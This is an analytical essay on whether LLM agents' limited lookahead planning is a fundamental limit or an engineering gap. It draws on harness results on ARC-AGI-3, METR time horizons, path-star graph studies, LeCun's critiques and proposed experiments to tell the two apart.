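
GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 7.8% and 38.3% come from different sets of games, as Agentpedia, a guide to AI agents, points out, so they are not a before and after. The right starting point for the 38.3% is 13.3%, on the same public games. Many news reports also compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these scores come from different harnesses and that TNW's own earlier coverage made the same comparison.

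Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in the Standard harness added 55 points, and then replacing that harness with the Provider Adapter added another 37. This shows that a better model can add more than a better harness, even on a benchmark where the harness matters a lot. It doesn't contradict the Binding Constraint Thesis, because the two models are far apart in strength.

The Provider Adapter adds memory of the model's own reasoning, but not search or a plan. Better memory can still have a large effect. OpenAI describes one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first level. With OpenAI's harness, which also keeps earlier reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

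The costs fit this explanation, since an agent that has forgotten its earlier reasoning has to use more tokens to work things out again. ARC Prize paid about $26,000 for the Standard run of GPT-6 Astra and $19,000 for the better-scoring Provider Adapter run. TNW reports that when the model solved the same game in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast in the Provider Adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

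Memory and planning are hard to separate completely, though. Suppose a model plans five moves, but the harness discards its reasoning after the first. On the next call, the model has to plan again from the new board, and it may choose a different plan. A harness that keeps the reasoning preserves the plan along with the rules the model has discovered. Some of the 37 points may therefore come from keeping plans between calls. The model still made those plans, so in the terms of the last section this is elicitation. An experiment could separate the effect of remembering rules from that of keeping plans by saving the model's notes on the rules but deleting its intended moves.

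ARC Prize found that, beyond remembering, GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, and that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This efficiency is some evidence that it looked more than one step ahead, but understanding the rules quickly also reduces wasted moves, and the overall score combines planning with exploration and memory.

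A harness designed for particular games can fail to help on others. According to Noqta, ARC Prize tested a harness built around specific public games, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with it on one game and 0% on another. ARC Prize therefore keeps custom harnesses off its main leaderboard but allows general features that any customer can switch on.

Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores may come from different games. General software could plausibly help a great deal here, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) went to an entry that used only a small language model. Its harness turns each game into variables in a Python program, and the model plays by writing and running code. Such code can also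 simulate moves, so the harness could give the model a way to look ahead as well as a better view of the board.

### Time horizons are not planning horizons

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is called the time horizon, which can be mistaken for a measure of how far ahead a model plans. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, defines it as the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. It was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%.

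These figures measure how long a task is, and a long task may need very little planning. MAKER's million moves in the Tower of Hanoi needed a planning horizon of one step. Conversely, a chess player may need only a minute to choose a move that depends on what happens six moves later.

A model's time horizon can grow greatly without any change in planning. Under the earlier assumption of compounding errors, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task that an agent completes half the time. The rise from 3.5 to 214 minutes is a factor of 61, so an agent that cut its error rate per step by that factor would show about the same growth even if it looked no further ahead. Planning has probably improved too, though, because tasks that take people many hours usually include early decisions with late consequences, and models have become much better at these tasks.

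A harness can also raise a time horizon, like the other scores in this section, by catching errors or preserving memory. To measure planning depth, researchers would have to keep task length fixed and vary the delay between a choice and its consequence. For instance, a wrong choice at step 10 of a 100-step task could cause a failure at step 12 in one version and at step 90 in another. If an agent avoids the mistake in the first version but not in the second, task length can't explain the difference.

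## Telling a fundamental limit from an engineering gap

Suppose that, in tasks of equal length, an agent avoids mistakes whose consequences appear two steps later but not those whose consequences appear eighty steps later. Its planning is short-sighted, but we still don't know whether anyone can fix it. People who call this weakness "fundamental" may mean any of four things, and a result that refutes one may not refute the others.

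### Four meanings of "fundamental"

| Source of the limit | The claim | A result that would refute it | A result that wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| These weights | No harness can get this model to plan far ahead | The same model avoids distant traps in a new harness | A newer model avoids them |
| Next-token training | No model that learns only by predicting the next token plans far ahead | One such model does | A model with a different training objective does |
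| The transformer architecture | No training makes a transformer plan far ahead | Any transformer does, whatever its training | A different kind of network does |
| Bounded computation | No planner with this budget can solve the task | A person or program solves it on the same budget | A model solves shorter versions |

Better next-token training could refute the second claim, but it would not be evidence for or against the first, because it produces new weights and a model with the old ones may be as short-sighted as before. Success with a different training objective would refute the third claim but not the second.

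FLARE already refutes the first claim. A narrower version worth testing is that no harness can get the model to plan without doing the planning for it. Under this version, the harness may provide prompts, memory and an empty code sandbox, but not a search procedure or a plan. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own search programs in ARC-AGI-3. If those programs count as part of its planning, they are evidence against the narrower claim for that model.

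The fourth claim is true of some tasks, but the limit then comes from the task rather than from language models. A lock with 40 switches that opens only when every switch is in the right position, and otherwise gives no feedback, has about 1.1 trillion settings, so anyone without inside knowledge needs about 550 billion tries on average. If each switch clicks when it is right, 40 tries are enough. A model that fails on the silent lock does no worse than any other solver would, but one that fails on the clicking lock has a weakness that lack of computation doesn't explain.

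### Does next-token training reward short-sightedness?

In a transformer, the hidden state at one position feeds into the predictions at all later positions. Training adjusts each parameter using its gradient, which measures how the parameter affects the error, so an error on the fiftieth token can change how the model processes the tenth. This is the usual reply to the simplest argument for the second claim. That argument is that training scores a model on one token at a time, so the model learns to compute only what helps it predict the next token.

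Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient of the total error as

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

where ℓⱼ is the error at position j and θᵢ stands for the parameters as the model uses them at position i. The terms with j = i improve the current prediction. The terms with j > i reward the model for computing something at position i that will be useful later.

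A model might store information specifically for later use, making its current prediction somewhat worse, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. Or the information that helps with the current token might also happen to help later, which they call breadcrumbs. To tell these apart, they trained some models without the j > i terms and measured how much worse those models performed.

In one artificial task, the right output sometimes depended on a complicated function of each of the ten previous inputs. A small transformer with ordinary training had an error between 0.003 and 0.096. Without the j > i gradient terms, which adjust the computation at position i to reduce the loss at a later position j, the error was between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. So ordinary training can teach a model to prepare for later positions when the task requires it.

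On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. A model the size of the smallest GPT-2 had an error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 without the j > i terms. A version that couldn't use earlier hidden states had an error of 5.33, so most of the useful information in those states was breadcrumbs. The effect of pre-caching grew with model size in tests on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Current models are far larger, but we can't infer from their size how much they pre-cache.

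These results refute the simple argument, but preparing for later text is different from choosing well. The training text is fixed, so the same continuation follows whether the model favours A or B, and the gradients never reward B for leading somewhere better. If the people who wrote the text mostly chose B, the model will learn to predict B, and it can copy their foresight without having any of its own. This fails in situations that the training examples don't cover.

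Reinforcement learning does reward choices for their results, and developers use it to train reasoning models, so the second claim could be true without applying to those models. Wang and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning builds long-term decisions into a model's parameters, but object that it does this in advance, so the agent still can't revise an early commitment while it works. This objection is to acting without search, and it would apply to any training objective.

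### The path-finding failure

The best-known evidence for the second claim is a small path-finding task from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). Each graph is shaped like a star, with several arms leading out from a central point, and each arm is a chain of numbered points. The model reads all the links in random order, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first move requires a choice, because after that there is just one way forward.

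The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, on up to 200,000 of these graphs. The models fitted the training data but failed on new graphs of the same shape. They chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would, or 20% of the time with five arms.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, the standard training method in which the model is given the correct earlier tokens as it learns to predict the next one. Suppose the right path from the centre, 29, to the goal, 2, is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. To predict 59, the model is given 29, 12, 6 and only has to find the link that starts at 6. It quickly learns this shortcut for every point after 12. To predict 12 itself, it must trace the arm back from the goal, but once it has learned the shortcut, nothing else in the training teaches it to do that.

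Learning to trace the arm from that one token is hard because a nearly correct method gets no credit. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations, and one with four right operations predicts the first point no better than one with none. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Their experiments support this explanation. When they gave a trained model a random first point, it followed the arm from that point almost perfectly in nearly all settings, even though the arm usually led to the wrong place. When they trained models to write the path backwards from the goal, even small models learned the task, because every step was a simple lookup. Hiding the earlier tokens during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, though in most cases the models couldn't fit the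 training data.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no wrapper added afterwards can recover a plan that the model never learned. This is correct about the model, but a harness can still solve the task. The model picks an arm at random and follows it reliably. With five arms, ten independent attempts include the right path about 89% of the time, and a verifier can select it just by checking which path ends at the goal.

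The broader conclusion drew more criticism. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the path-star task as a proposed counter-example to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that small transformers fail on it even with only nine points, but found several minor changes that let them learn it with teacher forcing and next-token prediction.

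One successful change was to name a random point on the arm as the target during training, instead of always the last one. If the target is close to the centre, the model has to trace only one or two links. These easy cases teach it parts of the method it needs for the hard ones. Training on arms of different lengths also worked, as did training on certain branching trees and testing on stars. Frydenlund argues that all the successful changes help because they break the problem into smaller versions of itself, and that training on the original task fails because the task prevents this.

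This refutes the claim that next-token training can't teach a model to make this choice, but only for small graphs. Every method stopped working as the number or length of the arms grew, and the largest settings had five arms or 15 points per arm. With a setup closer to the original, naming a random target succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. Frydenlund also cites Saparov and colleagues, who found that transformers had trouble learning to search larger graphs of other shapes.

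Frydenlund goes further and suggests that the task's difficulty isn't planning. In some versions, the model could identify the first point of an arm but couldn't work out where the arm ended, even though following an arm involves no choice. But lookahead requires working out where an action leads, so this result is better described as a failure of forecasting than as a sign that the task has nothing to do with planning.

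Later work has mostly changed the training objective. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), transformers that also learned to predict their own next hidden state solved close to 100% of the star graphs in every shape tested. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that models that learned to predict two tokens at once solved the task by working backwards from the goal. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) had models run several steps ahead in their hidden states before writing a token, which improved results on mazes and Sudoku. All of these models are transformers, so the results count against the third claim. The results leave the second claim open because none of the models uses next-token prediction alone.

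### What a transformer can do in one pass

The third claim has a sounder basis than the path-finding failure, which Mamba shares. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only upwards through them. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of dependent calculations the model can do before it writes a token, however long the prompt is. A network with 60 layers can't do 1,000 calculations in one pass if each needs the result of the one before.

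The limit is less strict than it sounds, because a network can often shorten the chain. To find where an arm ends, the network can join pairs of links in one layer, join those pairs into stretches of four in the next, and so on. Frydenlund cites a proof that the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the arm's length, so a transformer can represent a solution that it fails to learn.

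Written reasoning removes the limit in principle. Each new token starts another pass that can use everything written so far, so the chain can be as long as the text. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical work showing that transformers can solve more kinds of problem when they write intermediate steps. The architecture therefore limits planning within one pass, but not when a model can write out its reasoning or a harness calls it many times. The four-in-a-row experiments are evidence that many models don't use what they write, but nothing in the architecture forces them to ignore it.

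### LeCun's case

Yann LeCun's objection to language models is usually quoted as an argument about compounding errors, which applies the earlier formula pⁿ to the tokens of an answer. In posts reproduced on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he argues that training can make errors rarer but can't eliminate the problem. His solution would be a fluent model that isn't autoregressive, meaning it doesn't generate each token from the ones before it.

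Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra of LeCun's formula but questions whether it describes real systems with verifiers, where errors may be neither independent nor permanent. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that compounding errors affect only how a model carries out a plan. If they are right, LeCun's formula is a reason to build harnesses, because the model may have learned a good plan that software could help it carry out by checking each step and backtracking.

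At a New York University seminar in September 2025, LeCun still called such models "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. But his wider case for building world models doesn't depend on the formula. These systems would learn how the world works, predict the results of their actions and choose accordingly. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) makes the related argument that, on long tasks, a language model works from a growing record that may contain its own errors, whereas a world model keeps a compact description of the current state and corrects it with feedback.

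A harness can supply much of that without a new architecture. MAKER, for instance, gave the model the current position of the disks on each call. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a language model predicts the next state in words. One of them put a search procedure around LLaMA-33B, with the model serving as its own simulator, and produced better plans than GPT-4 did using chain of thought.

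*From Tokens to States* (2026) gives a different reply, arguing that LeCun confuses a model's output with its internal workings. The output is tokens, but models that learn board games from lists of moves represent the board in their hidden states. This answers the claim that language models have no representation of the world, but it doesn't show that they can plan with one. The models in the grid and web-shop experiments often had the right information in their hidden states and still chose badly.

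LeCun's recent statements vary in strength. In March 2026, The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quoted him as calling language models useful for code but "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", which is a claim about a fundamental limit. In June, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he said that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". This is closer to a claim about speed, which makes the weakness an engineering gap that he expects another approach to close sooner. LeCun has a stake in the answer because his company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build world models.

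Yann LeCun's main evidence concerns the physical world. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, but that no company has built a fully self-driving car. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of the talk, says he accepts that language models do well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are more predictable. Even if he is right about driving, it doesn't follow that a language model can't plan a database migration. Software is also where a harness can most easily supply exact feedback.

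### Tests that would separate the explanations

The structural arguments leave a lot unsettled, so most of the evidence has to come from experiments. In this table, "limit" means the model can't take distant consequences into account when it chooses, and "gap" means it can once ordinary faults in the harness, execution or training are removed.

| Test | A limit predicts | A gap predicts | Known so far |
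|---|---|---|---|
| Longer delay, same number of steps | Success falls as the delay grows | Success stays level once memory and execution are reliable | Accuracy fell with the horizon in knowledge graphs, but the number of steps grew too |
| Good first action forced | Success rises sharply on every new task | Success rises little, or a prompt achieves the same | Forcing made all strategies equal in knowledge graphs |
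| Supplied plan against a sham | Only the supplied plan helps | The model's own plan helps as much | Plans beat shuffled words by 7 points, with mixed results for models' own plans |
| Exact simulator or value function | Correct forecasts help only if another component compares them | Correct forecasts are enough | Search with exact rules works well, but a program does the comparing |
| Retries against search at equal compute | Retries level off and search keeps improving | Retries catch up | Blocksworld tests matched time, but compared retries with feedback, not search |
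| Stronger models, same harness | Models keep taking distant traps | They take fewer | Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose greatly, but they combine several abilities |
| Unseen domains | Gains from training or a harness disappear | Gains carry over | A custom ARC-AGI-3 harness scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another |
| Cost as the horizon grows | The model's cost rises much faster than a good planning program's | The two rise at similar rates | Little direct evidence |

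The first five tests keep the weights fixed, so they are relevant to the first claim. The tests of stronger models and unseen domains are relevant to training and architecture, and the cost test is relevant to bounded computation.

**Delay.** Wang and colleagues found that as the required horizon grew, accuracy fell quickly for single-step choice and more slowly for lookahead. Their horizon was the length of the path to the answer, so questions that required more foresight also required more steps. The test from the last section fixes the number of steps and varies only the delay. An agent that always chose well but carried out each step correctly 99% of the time would complete a 20-step task about 82% of the time, whatever the delay. Accumulated execution errors therefore couldn't explain a decline as the delay grew. The harness should also repeat the relevant facts on every call, to rule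 out forgetting as the cause.

The **forced-actions** test shows where a failure starts, but not whether it can be fixed. On star graphs, models that chose arms at random could still follow any arm they were given. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) includes a version of the task that reveals the first two points and so removes the choice. A model that learns this version but fails the original can follow an arm but can't choose the right one. The original failure may still be an accident of training, as Frydenlund's results suggest.

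A better sham plan than shuffled words would be a readable plan for the same task that keeps the facts and policies but omits the one instruction that avoids the trap. If the full plan does much better, that instruction made the difference. If both plans help equally, the agent needed information about the task more than foresight. A third group of agents should write their own plans, to show how much of the benefit the model can produce for itself.

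Researchers should supply an exact simulator and an exact value function separately. The simulator gives the agent the state each action leads to, but the agent still has to compare the results. The value function also gives it the long-run worth of each state, so the action with the highest value is always right. In the A/B example, the value function would score A at 5 and B at 11. A model that chooses badly without help but well with the simulator was forecasting poorly. A model that chooses well only when it also has the values couldn't compare the outcomes or carry their worth back to the first action. If a model still takes A when given both values, the problem is more likely to be how it uses the information or what it prefers.

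FLARE simulates many runs for each decision, so it's unfair to compare it with an agent that gets only one extra attempt. The retrying agent should get the same number of tokens and an equally good verifier, and the researchers should repeat the comparison with several budgets. If retries level off at 25% while search continues to improve, more attempts aren't a substitute for lookahead. If the two curves meet, search was mainly a compute-heavy way to get more attempts.

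**Stronger models and transfer.** If a stronger transformer avoided more traps than an older one in the same harness, that would show the older model's failure wasn't a limit of the architecture. But the stronger model's developers may have trained it on similar tasks, so the test should use new rules as well as new examples. Frydenlund's models showed this kind of transfer on a small scale when they learned on trees and then solved stars. Convincing evidence of general planning would need a much larger difference between the training and test tasks, such as training on software tasks and testing on an unfamiliar trading game.

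Suppose a model needs 2,000 tokens to plan two steps ahead, 16,000 for three and 128,000 for four. Its token use grows eightfold with each added step, as it would in a full search with eight options at each step. If a planning program's compute only doubles over the same range, the task has some structure that the program uses and the model doesn't. If the program's compute also grows eightfold per step, the task itself may be hard, though someone could still find a better program.

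### An invented example

The following figures are invented. An agent attempts 20-step tasks in four harnesses. The important choice takes effect two steps later in half the tasks and eight steps later in the other half.

| Harness | Success at horizon 2 | Success at horizon 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 90% | 20% |
| Retries | 95% | 25% |
| Search | 95% | 80% |
| Supplied plan | 97% | 90% |

With a supplied plan, the agent completes 90% of the tasks at horizon 8, so it can carry out the steps. Poor execution therefore can't explain most of the 80% failure rate in the bare harness. There, the agent lacked something that the plan provides, and since the tasks are the same length, the delay is the most likely cause of the failures.

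Retries fix half of the failures at horizon 2 (5 out of 10 points) but only about 6% of them at horizon 8 (5 out of 80). If attempts were independent and the verifier perfect, a single retry would raise success at horizon 8 from 20% to 36%. The attempts must therefore be failing in similar ways, or the verifier must be missing successes. Search fixes 75% of the failures at horizon 8 and reduces the difference between the two horizons from 70 points to 15, while retries leave it at 70.

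This pattern refutes the claims that no harness can lengthen this system's horizon and that the tasks are too hard for any planner with the search's budget. It is not evidence about next-token training or the transformer architecture, because neither changed. A newer transformer in the bare harness might score 85% or still score 20%.

The table also doesn't show whether the improvement came from the model's planning or from the search. The search may have had exact rules and a program that compared the outcomes, with the model only listing possible actions. The researchers could test this by replacing the model's proposals with random legal actions. If success at horizon 8 stayed near 80%, the search would account for nearly all of it, whereas a fall to 30% would mean the model's proposals matter a lot. They could also ask the model to write its own plan first. A score of 85% with that plan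 would suggest that the bare harness had failed to bring out an ability the model already had.

The search and the supplied plan may also have hidden advantages. The search may have used 50 times as many tokens as the retries, and the plan may have contained facts that the agent didn't know. With 100 tasks in each cell, chance could easily explain a difference between 20% and 25%, but not one between 25% and 80%. And with only two horizons, we can't tell whether search would still work at a horizon of 16 or would collapse there as the bare harness does at 8.

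### Claims that no result could refute

Both sides sometimes state their view in a form that no experiment could count against. The easiest way for optimists to do this is to call any fix "scaffolding". If the word covers a chess engine or an expert's plan, scaffolding can obviously repair myopic planning, because it includes anything that plans. A failure won't refute this version, since an optimist can always reply that nobody has built the right harness yet.

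Sceptics can use the same word to dismiss every success. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a forum essay about models of early 2025, describes a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares. Several models made illegal moves, and GPT-4.5 declared a 30-move solution to be the shortest, although an online solver had found one with 15 moves. But when the author asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general before giving it this one, it wrote a program that found a 15-move solution. A commenter reports that OpenAI's o3 wrote a search program without this hint. Sceptics and optimists can still disagree about whether to credit the program or the model that wrote it, and further successes of this kind won't settle the matter until they agree on what counts as the model's own planning.

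The essay's author also says that if future models succeed at all the listed tasks, this "will not update my position at all". This is reasonable in one respect, because developers may train their models on the list, and success would then show nothing about unfamiliar problems. But if failure counts as evidence for the position and success never counts against it, the list can't test the position. New puzzles that the author kept private would avoid the problem.

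The author says, however, that renewed progress in generalization from larger models would be a reason to reconsider. The author was first about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture, but lowered this to at most 30% after discussion in the comments. One commenter proposed a deadline by asking whether the observations would hold through late 2025, which is much easier to check than a general claim about what language models lack.

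A definition can protect a claim from counter-examples, just as refusing to count successes can. Wang and colleagues define reasoning as choosing each step by a local score, then conclude that planning can't be reduced to reasoning. The definition makes this conclusion unsurprising, because a chain of thought that compared later outcomes and acted on them would no longer be reasoning in their sense, so it couldn't be a counter-example. But experiments like the one on four-in-a-row can test the claim that real models choose steps this way.

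A claim that could prove either side wrong would have to fix its terms in advance. For instance, a sceptic might predict that by the end of 2027 no language model will avoid more than half of the traps with a ten-step delay in games invented after its training. The harness could provide memory and an empty code sandbox, but no search procedure or game-specific advice, and the model could use up to 100,000 tokens per game. The two sides would also have to agree beforehand whether a search program written by the model counts as the model's own work.
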